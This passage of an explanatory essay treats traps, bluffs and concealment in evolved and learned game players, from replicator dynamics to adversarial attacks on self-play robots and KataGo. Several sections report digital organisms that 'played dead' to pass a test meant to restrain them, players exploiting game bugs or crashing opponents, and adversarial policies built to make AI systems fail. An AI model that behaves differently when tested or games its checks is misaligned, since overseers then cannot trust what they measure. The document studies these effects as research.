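Starting from any other mixture of all four types, the shares cycle. Suppose that 75% of the opponents are naive and one player in 16 sets the trap. Players who set traps do better than those who don't, so traps spread. Once more than one player in 16 sets them, naive opponents do worse than careful ones and begin to decline. Traps keep spreading until the naive share falls to half, when 27% of players set them. Both then decline. When traps are back to one in 16, the naive share has fallen to its minimum of 25% and begins to rise, because careful opponents now do worse than naive ones. Traps keep declining until the naive share is back to half. By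 then only one player in 400 sets them, and they start to spread again.

Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, analyses equations of exactly this form and gives a quantity that never changes as the shares move. For the present numbers it is

$$H = 0.8\ln x + 0.8\ln(1-x) + 0.1\ln y + 1.5\ln(1-y)$$

$H$ is highest at the rest point, and the mixtures that share any given lower value of $H$ form a closed loop around it. A population therefore repeats the same cycle forever, and its starting mixture determines how wide that cycle is.

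| Range of the naive share | Range of the trap share | Average trap share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 2.5% to 12% | 6.25% |
| 25% to 75% | 0.25% to 27% | 6.25% |
| 10% to 90% | 0.0007% to 53% | 6.25% |

The last column is the same in every row, and the reason takes two lines of algebra. Dividing the opponents' equation by $x(1-x)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = 0.1 - 1.6y$$

Over a complete cycle, $x$ returns to where it started, so the left side adds up to zero. The average of $0.1 - 1.6y$ is therefore also zero, so the average of $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{16}$. By the same argument, the other equation implies that half of the opponents are naive on average.

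### Why traps stay rare

The figure of one in 16 comes from the opponents' payoffs. A careful opponent scores 1.5 points more than a naive one in a game with a trap and 0.1 less in a game without one. Caution therefore breaks even when one game in 16 has a trap, because the 1.5 points gained in that game equal the total lost in the other 15. If traps are more common than that, naive opponents die out faster than careful ones, and the trap loses its victims.

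Traps become rarer when each one wins more points. If a trap won 2 points from a naive opponent instead of 1, caution would save 2.5 points, and the break-even point would fall to one trap in 26 games. The average naive share would also fall, from 50% to about 31%, because traps would be worthwhile with fewer naive opponents. Traps become more common when caution loses more points. If caution lost none, naive opponents would never become more common again, and traps would eventually disappear for good.

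The rest point is also the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures at which neither side can gain by changing only its own. A player who set the trap at random in one game out of 16 would average 0.25 points against both naive and careful opponents, more than the 0.2 that sound play guarantees. Even a player who assumes the worst therefore benefits from setting the trap occasionally, provided that the opponent must choose between naive and careful play without knowing whether the trap will be set. But no program in the evolving population calculates this mixture. Each program either always sets the trap or never does, and the one in 16 is an average over many programs and a long time.

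The same cycle appears in the battle of the sexes, a model of mating that Richard Dawkins introduced. Males are either faithful or philanderers, who leave the female to raise the young alone. Females are either "fast" or "coy", and coy females insist on a long courtship. *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey, 2007) describes how philanderers flourish among fast females until coy ones take over. Faithful males then do better, and as they spread, long courtship becomes a waste of time, so fast females return and philanderers follow. The philanderer corresponds to the trap and the fast female to the naive opponent.

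### What the equations leave out

Hofbauer lists the absence of mutation among the replicator equation's essential assumptions, since a strategy that is absent at the start can never appear. Evolved programs, however, mutate all the time, and Hofbauer notes that mutation generally makes a rest point of this kind stable. If each type in the trap game turns into the other at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, the rest point moves only slightly, to about 41% naive opponents and 6.7% traps, but a population that starts nearby now spirals in towards it.

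The equation also assumes an infinitely large population. One player in 16 is about six programs in a population of 100 (the number of Tron agents that played people) and about one of Chellapilla and Fogel's 15 parents. At the low point of the middle cycle in the table, a population of 100 would probably have no traps left, and without mutation they could not return.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, simulated the battle of the sexes in finite populations and found that the copying rule affects whether populations drift into wider cycles. In one version, a random individual compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to switch if the other has done better. Populations of every finite size then drifted outwards, though larger ones did so more slowly. In another version, fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring replace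 random members. Small populations still drifted outwards, but those above a critical size drifted inwards.

Cremer and colleagues show that even with an inward drift, chance eventually eliminates two of the four types, but the time this takes grows steeply with population size. With 100 males and 100 females, fewer than 0.1% of their simulated populations had lost a type after 100 generations. However, their payoffs kept every type near half of its population, and a type that averages one in 16 is much easier to lose.

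Real games also offer each side far more than two strategies. In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) study zero-sum games in which some equilibrium gives every strategy a share. They prove that a population following the replicator equation still returns again and again arbitrarily close to where it started, for almost any starting point. Its path need not repeat exactly, although it does when each side has two strategies. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of games among many players and finds that the long-run averages still match the equilibrium. Boone and Piliouras also show that if no equilibrium includes every strategy, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out.

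The trap would disappear if a mutation produced a third type of opponent that is careful when it sees the bait and naive otherwise. This opponent would do as well as a careful one against the trap and as well as a naive one against sound play, so the trap would not be part of any equilibrium and would die out. Traps last in the two-type model because careful opponents are careful all the time, which makes them do worse against sound play. In an actual game, a trap should survive longest when opponents cannot easily tell it from a sound move, or when the ability to recognise it is hard to evolve.

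The equation makes growth proportional to differences in payoff, whereas Chellapilla and Fogel kept the better half. Their checkers populations showed no sign of cycling. The model explains how traps can appear and disappear, but its numbers don't predict the results of any particular experiment.

### The same trap inside one learning program

A single program can acquire a trap without any population. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its own policy according to the results of its play. One common method stores an estimated value for each move and, after every game, shifts the value of the move it played towards the result:

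$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(R - Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the stored value, $R$ is the result and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 1 in the first game, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in the second, $\tfrac{1}{3}$ in the third and so on, $Q$ is exactly the average of the results so far.

Suppose the program sets the trap five times and meets opponents who are naive, naive, careful, naive and careful. The results are 1, 1, −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the stored value, which is the average result so far, is 1, 1, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.4 after each game. With 60% naive opponents, it will stay close to 0.4 in the long run, while the value of sound play approaches 0.24, so a program that chooses the option with the higher value will set the trap.

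The average of 0.4 doesn't show why the trap works, since a move that earned exactly 0.4 against every opponent would have the same value. Unlike trappy minimax, the learning program has only this average, and nobody could tell from it how many opponents had been naive without also knowing the payoffs.

Unlike evolution, many learning methods give credit to separate positions within a game. They adjust the value of each position towards the value of the one that follows, so the value of a win passes backwards from the end of the game. The tic-tac-toe trap against a child who always chooses a corner is an example. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$, a win is worth 1, and all other values start at 0. After the first win, the position with the fork has a value of 0.5 and the position with the bait is still at 0. After the second win they are at 0.75 and 0.25, and after the third at 0.875 and 0.5. The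 program learns the end of the trap first and then the moves that lead to it. It still has to play the whole sequence by chance once, but after that the two halves of the trap do not each have to win games on their own.

If the child picks a free square at random instead, and the adjustments are small enough, the value of the baited position settles near $\tfrac{1}{3}$, the opposite corner's average value in the original example. The program reaches this value without listing the child's possible replies or estimating their probabilities.

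A learned trap also depends on opponents continuing to make mistakes. Suppose the stored values are 0.4 for the trap and 0.24 for sound play, $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.1, and the opponents suddenly become careful. The trap's value falls to 0.31 after one loss and 0.229 after two, and the program switches to sound play. If naive opponents return later, its value for the trap will not recover unless the program sometimes tries the move that looks worse. Learning programs are usually designed to do this, and it brings back moves that had disappeared, as mutation does in a population.

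For some learning rules, the likeness to evolution is mathematically exact. Boone and Piliouras describe the replicator equation as the continuous-time version of a learning rule called multiplicative weights. A program that follows this rule keeps a weight for each strategy and plays each strategy with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with what the strategy earned, or would have earned if played. If two such programs played the trap game and adjusted their weights in very small steps, $y$ would be the probability that one of them set the trap and $x$ the probability that the other played naively. Both probabilities would follow the same equations as before and go through the same cycles.

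## Bait, sabotage and concealment in other evolved players

The Tron agents that boxed people in had played thousands of different visitors, so it is hard to say which human mistakes, if any, shaped their play. An opponent's influence is easier to trace when a population evolves against a single opponent with known rules. Inführ (2010) evolved players this way in *Automatic Generation of 2-AntWars Players with Genetic Programming*, a thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, and some of them seemed to use one of their ants as bait.

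### An ant that drew the hunter away

In 2-AntWars, each player controls two ants on a board 20 squares wide and 13 high. The players start at opposite edges, and 32 pieces of food are placed at random, half on each side. On each turn, a player moves one of its ants by one square. Each ant sees two squares in every direction and has 40 moves. The player who collects more food wins. An ant that steps onto an enemy ant starts a fight, which holds both in place for five rounds and then knocks the defender out of the game. If another ant joins, its side wins the fight at once.

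An evolved player consists of six small programs. Each is a tree of statements, which evolution assembles from a list of 91. The statements include if-then tests, distances between squares and a ready-made command that finds the directions leading to the nearest food.

| Programs | What they produce | What improves their score |
|---|---|---|
| Two movement programs and a decision program | Possible moves for each ant, and the choice of which ant goes | Collecting more food |
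| Belief program | An estimate of where food is on squares out of view | Matching the real position of the food |
| Two prediction programs | A guess at where each enemy ant is | Matching the real position of the ant |

The population was a ring of 1,000 players. To fill each place in the next generation, the computer ranked the seven players within three places of it and went down the ranking, taking each with probability one half. It did this separately for the movement, belief and prediction programs, then applied crossover and mutation. An improvement could spread by at most six places per generation and needed about 166 generations to fill the ring, so different strategies could coexist for a long time.

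Unlike the Tron agents, these players kept a record of the squares and food they had seen. They also had an opponent model, in the form of prediction programs that estimated where the enemy was. But the movement programs received no enemy positions, and none of the statements Inführ lists for the decision program could read the predictions. The programs that moved the ants had direct information about an enemy only when it was fighting one of their own ants or had knocked one out. A prediction could influence them only indirectly, by changing the belief program's estimate of where food was. No statement calculated how an opponent would reply to a move.

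Inführ wrote several opponents by hand. One, called Hunter, uses one ant to hunt and the other to collect food. The hunting ant moves whenever it can. It attacks any enemy ant within one move and otherwise heads for the enemy, preferably picking up food on the way. The gathering ant moves only when the hunting ant can't.

The evolved players had difficulty against Hunter because they usually spent all 40 moves of one ant before moving the other. The hunting ant could cross the board and knock out the second ant while it was still at the start. The best evolved players began to beat Hunter consistently only after 700 of the run's 1,000 generations.

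Inführ suggests that the deciding factor may have been a change in which ant went first. In games played by the last generation's best player, ant 1 left the start to look for food. Hunter's hunting ant starts in the same row as ant 1, so it was likely to find ant 1 first. It followed ant 1 across the board and caught it only after ant 1 had eaten some food and was far from ant 2. Crossing the board takes 19 of the hunting ant's 40 moves, and after the chase it had too few left to reach ant 2. Ant 2 then collected food undisturbed, because Hunter's gathering ant doesn't hunt.

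The evolved player needed only the rule "move ant 1 until it cannot move, then move ant 2" and a reasonable way of finding food. Ant 1, the bait, drew the hunting ant away by leaving the start. One of the prediction programs tracked the hunting ant quite accurately across the board, but the program that steered the bait had no access to its predictions.

There is better evidence here than in Tron that selection favoured the behaviour because of its effect on the opponent. Every game in this run was against Hunter, and Inführ found the switch to ant 1 in five groups of players and saw it spread. In the runs against a stationary opponent and against the first versions of two other hand-written players, most of the successful players moved ant 2 first. But each of these was a single run, because one run took about a day, and Inführ does not report how often the hunting ant took the bait. A simple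 test would be to make Hunter hunt with the ant in ant 2's row instead. If ant 1 went first because it was good bait, ant 2 should then evolve to go first.

### Simpler ways to exploit a fixed opponent

About once per match, some of the players that evolved against Hunter also sent their second ant to help in a fight. Inführ argues that this was not just coincidence, since Hunter, which had no rule for doing so, rarely did the same. But the comparison is unfair, because Hunter's gathering ant is still at the far edge of the board when the first fight starts and cannot arrive within five rounds, whereas the evolved player's ants begin two squares apart.

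Another opponent, the second version of a player called Greedy, also moved one ant at a time and left its other ant waiting. This time the evolved players attacked the waiting ant. In the early generations, a program that just walked one ant east did better than most random programs. If that ant was ant 2, it ran into Greedy's waiting ant, which had started in the same row, and knocked it out. Starting fights with ant 2 then became more common, and by the end of the run the most aggressive players made up more than half of the population. The attack could therefore begin as a side effect of crossing the board and spread because it won food.

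Inführ then ran the experiment again with 2,000 players and 2,000 generations, and the same aggression did not develop. The players from both runs played about as well as Greedy. Whether a strategy such as the bait spreads through a run may therefore depend a good deal on chance.

Other players exploited an opponent called Scorched Earth, whose ants marched to the middle of the board at the start and ignored any food they passed. The evolved players sent an ant into Scorched Earth's half early and ate the food there. Inführ also lists hiding ants among the strategies that evolved. Ants see only two squares ahead, however, so an ant that stopped moving far from the enemy would also look hidden.

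### A first move that crashed the opponent

An opponent's weakness may have nothing to do with how it plays. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a tournament in a graduate class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most of the programs chose their moves by search, but one was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move.

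This network won many games by making its first move extremely far away. The move did nothing to build a line of five, but the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

The network could make such a move because its output units used an exponential function, which allowed a wide range of coordinates. Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs to get $u$ and plays at coordinate $e^u$. If $u$ is 2, the coordinate is about 7, and if $u$ is 10, it is about 22,000. Mutations that raise a few weights can therefore turn an ordinary move into a very distant one. An opponent that stores the board as a square grid, with one byte per square, would need nearly 500 megabytes to include a mark 22,000 squares along and 22,000 up, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

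The move fits the definition of a trap, although the opponent's wrong reply is a crash rather than a bad move. Its average value is high if most opponents store the whole grid, but its worst-case value is poor, because an opponent that stores only the marks, not the empty squares between them, survives and is effectively a move ahead. The network received only the board as input and had no information about any opponent's memory. Crashing the opponent's program is the aim of the programming game Core War, but in this tournament it was only one way to win.

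The story is an anecdote. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and selected the best for a collection of 32, whose contributors became co-authors. This story includes no count of wins or crashes and no description of the opponents the network met while it was evolving. It shows that evolution can produce this kind of sabotage, but the collection can't show how often, because the organisers were looking for surprising results. Inführ mentions a similar case in work by Salge and colleagues on a turn-based strategy game, where some evolved strategies crashed the game because a crash did not count as a loss.

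The collection also contains a case of bait. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops on platforms. The evolved player's policy turned screen pixels into actions, and selection depended on the score. The player baited an enemy into jumping off with it and collected the points for killing the enemy. Because a bug kept the game from taking away a life, the player could repeat this until the time limit. Here too the evidence is a recorded example rather than a count across many runs.

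### Digital organisms that played dead

The collection also includes a case of concealment. Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured every new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The copying speed in the main population stayed level for a time and then rose anyway.

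Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they seemed harmless in the test but copied quickly elsewhere. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up an organism's copying, and some organisms then evolved to perform them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then still copy faster than its ancestors. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

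Ofria's test deleted the fast copiers that copied quickly during the test and left those that happened not to. The organisms could therefore evolve what Lehman and colleagues call "playing dead" without representing a test or an examiner.

### Robots whose lights misled their rivals

Researchers in Lausanne studied concealment in a controlled experiment, described in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007). They placed ten simulated robots at a time in a square arena, three metres on each side, with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. For every twentieth of a second, a robot gained one point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each trial lasted a minute.

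The robots could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but giving away the position of the food could put a robot at a disadvantage, because only eight of the ten robots could fit around it and they sometimes pushed each other aside.

A robot's controller was a very simple neural network. It had ten inputs. Eight gave the amounts of red and blue light in the four quarters of the robot's view, one indicated food and one indicated poison. These were connected directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light, and evolution set the 30 connection weights. The robot switched on its light when

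$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i x_i > 0$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $w_i$ is its weight for the light. The food and poison inputs faded gradually after the robot left the paper, by half in about 0.7 seconds, and this was the controller's only memory.

One strongly negative weight is enough to make such a robot misleading. Suppose the visual inputs contribute 0.5 to the sum and the weight of the food input is −0.9. The sum is 0.5 away from the food, so the light is on, and −0.4 at the food, so the light is off. The controller has no way to represent what another robot believes or wants, yet the robot appears to be hiding its discovery while sending its rivals elsewhere.

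Floreano and colleagues varied kinship and the level of selection, two conditions that should determine whether revealing the food's location is worthwhile. The ten robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated. The parents of the next generation were either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots from the best 20% of colonies. For each of the four combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations. They also evolved control populations of robots whose blue lights did not work.

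| Robots in a colony | Parents of the next generation | Where the robots tended to use the light | Colony performance compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Far from food in all 20 populations | Lower |

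The pattern makes sense given whose genes benefit from the signal. If all the robots in a colony are identical, a robot gives up its place at the food only to a copy of itself. If whole colonies reproduce together, a robot also benefits when its unrelated neighbours find the food. But when unrelated robots compete as individuals, a robot can lose its place among the best 20% if a rival feeds.

In the honest populations, robots responded to blue light according to what it signalled. With identical robots and selection of colonies, they were attracted to the light in all 12 populations that used it near food, and avoided it in seven of the eight that used it near poison. In the last row of the table, robots used their lights far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they were still attracted to blue light.

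Floreano and colleagues trace this behaviour back to the early generations, when the robots switched their lights on and off at random. As the robots became better at finding food and staying near it, more of them gathered there and made the area brighter, even though no robot was signalling. Following blue light therefore helped robots find food, and the habit spread. Shining away from the food became advantageous only after that. The attraction to blue light weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the signal had stopped being useful.

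### How the concealment evolved

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They evolved two sets of 20 populations of unrelated robots under individual selection. In one set, the robots had to flash at random, with an even chance of being lit at each moment, while in the other, their use of the light could evolve.

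To measure how much the lights gave away, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light in each. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, until the robot reached it. If these shares are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the information in the light is

$$I = \frac{\ln 4 - H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

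$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $I$ is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the brightest one. For example, if the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, $I$ is 0.12.

In the random-light populations, the area around the food was significantly brighter than the rest of the arena in every generation after the second. The robots became attracted to blue light after generation 9 and remained so. The light from robots crowded around the food was therefore enough to reveal where the food was, even though no robot could adjust its own light.

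In the other populations, the information rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16, then fell sharply until generation 46. The robots used their lights less, especially near the food, and after generation 52 they were significantly less likely to be lit near food than near poison. Their attraction to blue light also fell. On a scale from −1 (avoidance) to 1 (attraction), it averaged 0.06 in later generations, compared with 0.20 in the random-light populations.

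These results support concealment more clearly than luring. The robots became less likely to use their lights away from the food as well as near it, though the decline near the food was greater. If lighting up away from the food had been a good way to draw rivals off, selection should have preserved it. The apparent false signal in the 2007 experiment may partly be the light that remained elsewhere after the robots stopped lighting up at the food. That light still seems to have misled other robots, since colonies with working lights performed worse.

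### Why this is stronger evidence than a striking game

Funes could show that a Tron agent had boxed someone in, but not what would have happened under different conditions. The robot experiments varied the conditions that were supposed to cause the behaviour, and the behaviour changed. All 20 populations of unrelated robots under individual selection evolved to use the light away from food, while the other treatments evolved useful signals. A mere quirk of the controller or arena should have made identical robots do this too, since they had the same controllers and arena.

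The random-light populations, a second comparison, show that robots learned to follow blue light even when no robot could conceal anything, and that the light kept revealing the food unless its use could evolve. The researchers also measured every robot in every population rather than picking out games that looked clever. It is therefore reasonable to call the concealment a selected effect, meaning that it spread because of what it did to the robots' rivals. An even more direct test would make the robots unable to see blue light. Being lit at the food would then attract no rivals, so selection should no longer reduce it.

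Lehman and colleagues add an anecdote about competing robots that kept their lights on at the food but drove behind it, which hid the light from the others. Their source is a personal communication, and they give no numbers. A robot that moves around the food will spend some time behind it anyway, so the anecdote needs a comparison like those in the rest of the experiment.

### Why some robots kept their lights on

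Concealment never became complete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never used their lights near the food, but 11.2% had them on there more than half the time. About a third of the robots avoided blue light, and about another third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average.

Mitri and colleagues explain this by feedback between the signal and the response. A robot that lights up at the food loses points only if others follow the light. As more robots conceal the food, the light becomes less informative and others follow it less, so a robot that still lights up loses fewer points. Selection against lighting up therefore weakens as concealment spreads, until it removes lit robots only as fast as mutation produces them. The researchers found stronger selection against light near the food when robots were more attracted to light, but the link was weak, with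 an average correlation of 0.13 that was significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

They also tested the role of mutation by reducing its rate, and that of crossover, a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. The robots then had their lights on for 8% of their time near the food instead of 12%. But the total information in the light did not fall. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots had become better at finding the food, and the larger crowd there made up for each robot using its light less.

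## Traps and bluffs learned by reinforcement learning and self-play

The robots gained less from darkening their lights at the food as their rivals stopped following blue light. But concealment can help even against opponents who never make a mistake, if the game hides some information from them. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough that this benefit can be calculated exactly.

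### A bluff and a trap in a three-card game

The deck contains a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either bets another chip or checks, which means betting nothing. After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. After a check, the second player can also check, which ends the betting, or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if a bet was called, and one otherwise.

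Kuhn found that the first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, one for each value of $a$ from 0 to $\tfrac{1}{3}$:

| First player's card | First move | After checking and facing a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet with probability $a$, otherwise check | Fold |
| Queen | Check | Call with probability $a + \tfrac{1}{3}$ |
| King | Bet with probability $3a$, otherwise check | Call |

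A Jack loses whenever the players compare cards, so betting it is a bluff that wins only if the other player folds. A King wins every comparison, and checking it is a trap because it suggests a weaker card and may draw a bet from a player who would have folded to a bet.

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. With the King, this player always bets or calls. With the Queen, the player calls a third of bets and never bets. With the Jack, the player never calls but bets after a third of checks.

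Against this opponent, the first player earns the same average with a King by betting or checking. If the first player bets, the second player folds a Jack and calls with a Queen one time in three, so the average gain is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tfrac{4}{3}) = \tfrac{7}{6}$ chips. If the first player checks, the second player checks a Queen but bets a Jack one time in three and loses two chips, which again gives $\tfrac{7}{6}$. Betting the Jack loses the second player no more on average than checking it, because the second player cannot tell whether the first player checked a King or a Queen, and the first player sometimes folds a Queen to the bet.

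The first player bets the King three times as often as the Jack because one bet in four is then a bluff. A second player who calls four such bets with the Queen wins two chips once and loses two chips three times. The average loss is one chip per call, the same as for folding. If bluffs were more common, the second player should always call with the Queen, and if they were rarer, always fold it.

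Suppose the first player is honest instead, always betting the King and checking the other cards. A perfect opponent folds to every bet, so the King wins only one chip. On average, the Jack loses one chip and the Queen loses at least a third of a chip, as they do in equilibrium. The honest player therefore loses $\tfrac{1}{9}$ of a chip per hand, while the equilibrium player loses only $\tfrac{1}{18}$. Concealment improves the first player's worst-case result here, whereas the trap in tic-tac-toe did not.

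The first player needs only one kind of concealment, and either one gives the same loss of $\tfrac{1}{18}$. With $a = 0$, the player never bets the Jack and checks every King. With $a = \tfrac{1}{3}$, the player bluffs with a third of the Jacks and bets every King.

### Bluffing learned from regrets

A program can learn to play this way with a simple rule called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program keeps a table of the situations a player can face, such as moving first with the Jack. For each action in each situation, it stores a running total of regret, which is how much more the action would have earned than the program's current mixture of actions. In each round, the program goes through all the possible deals and updates the totals. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their totals, counting negative totals as zero.

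At the start, both players act at random. Betting the Jack wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. Checking it averages −1.25, partly because the untrained program still calls some bets with the Jack. Choosing between the two at random averages −0.875, so betting has a regret of 0.375 and checking has a regret of −0.375. As a result, the program always bets the Jack in the second round.

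By then the second player, which learns by the same rule, calls with the Queen as well as the King, so betting the Jack loses two chips, while checking would have lost one. The total for checking rises by 1 to 0.625, and the total for betting stays at 0.375. The second player has also begun to bet after every check, so checking the King would have earned 2 chips, while betting it earns 1.5.

| Round | Probability of betting the Jack | Probability of betting the King |
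|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 75% |

In its third round, the program bluffs with some of its Jacks and sets a trap with a quarter of its Kings. The probabilities keep rising and falling in later rounds, but in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. A program that only averaged the results of each move and then played the better one, as in the earlier example of learned move values, could not settle on such a mixture.

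The rule does look ahead during training, since it calculates what each action would have earned. But it counts only chips, and the table doesn't represent what the opponent believes or could be misled about. The finished first player is a table of action probabilities for six situations, which it looks up by its card and the betting so far.

### Bodies that won by falling over

Larger games don't fit in a table, so researchers usually train neural networks to play them, and self-play is then not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for opponents that could exploit weaknesses left by such training. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps and kept these "victims" fixed. They then trained an adversary against each victim for 20 million steps, rewarding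 it only for the result of the game. The adversary had no access to the victim's network and could learn about the victim only by playing it.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, two human-shaped robots start face to face, and the victim has to run past its opponent to a finish line. A normal opponent, trained together with the victim, blocked the victim in 47% of games. The adversary won 86% of games, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the victim fell over without being touched.

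The victim's network received the positions of its opponent's joints as input. To test whether these inputs caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced them with fixed values from a typical starting position, so the victim could no longer observe its opponent's movements.

| Opponent | Opponent's wins when the victim could see it | Opponent's wins when the victim could not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
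| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

Blindfolding the victim made it worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary's posture therefore won through its effect on the victim's inputs. The posture is an extreme trap in the sense used here, because it has a high average value against the victim and almost none against the same victim blindfolded.

The opponent's strange behavior alone did not explain the result. In You Shall Not Pass, an opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shootout they won between 30% and 50%, so some victims were easy to disrupt in that game.

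In sumo wrestling, the robot that falls first loses, so the adversary could not lie down. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of its games, fewer than the best normal opponents did. The method also did badly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues had expected this because an adversary with fewer joints controls fewer of the victim's inputs, but changing the body also changes the wrestling, which could also explain the result.

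The adversary's training used no search and no explicit opponent model. It rewarded whatever posture made the victim lose, much as selection would have. However, a network can learn on its own to make predictions during training, and the win rates cannot show whether this one did.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the You Shall Not Pass victim further against its adversary, and the adversary's share of wins fell to around 10%. But when they repeated the attack on the improved victim, the new adversary won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the victim, so the defence did force it to make physical contact.

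### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudged

These robots were far from expert at their games, and a much stronger player might not have such weaknesses. To test this, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore continuations before KataGo moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches, and 64 per move are enough for superhuman play. The network trains on games KataGo plays against itself, learning to imitate the moves the search chose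 and to predict the results.

Wang and colleagues built an attacker with a similar design, but trained it on games against fixed copies of KataGo. It began with random weights and played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it improved. The first successful attacker exploited a loophole by creating positions where KataGo passed and ended the game. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but the scoring rules gave the attacker the win. The researchers closed this loophole with a rule against early passing and trained another attacker, which found a deeper weakness.

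*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the second attack. The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere, until the attacker captures it and wins the game.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
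|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which decided whether the ring was closed. The activity differed clearly in a few channels of the network's 26th layer, but not in earlier layers. This shows where part of the problem lies, but not why it occurs. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network judges a group's safety by a local calculation that works for ordinary groups but fails for larger ones.

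The attacker plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked as a novice. Its moves work only because KataGo responds to them incorrectly.

A deeper search should expose a trap if it reaches far enough ahead to see the punishment. In ten lost games, Wang and colleagues found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and had it search longer there. It had chosen wrongly in all ten at 1,600 visits, but at 500,000 it chose a correct move in eight. The attacker's training also included games against KataGo with far more search, and the traps seem to have become deeper. In 25 wins by an early attacker against KataGo at low search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins by the fully trained attacker against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. This may be partly because a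 deeper search avoids shallow traps, so that the attacker wins only with deep ones. But the fully trained attacker won about three quarters of its games at that setting, so Wang and colleagues consider this effect small. In five further positions, KataGo did not find a correct move even with a billion visits.

### How much of the attack was planned

Unlike the Tron agents, which could not represent an opponent, this attacker had an unusually accurate opponent model. It chose its moves by tree search, with 600 visits per move. Whenever the search reached a position with KataGo to move, it ran a copy of KataGo's own network to get the reply, which trappy minimax could not do. The search could therefore show, before the attacker played a move, that KataGo was likely to answer it badly.

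The attacker's model of KataGo was accurate but left out KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues examined five games that the attacker had lost from winning positions. When they let the attacker simulate enough of KataGo's search, it found the correct move in all five.

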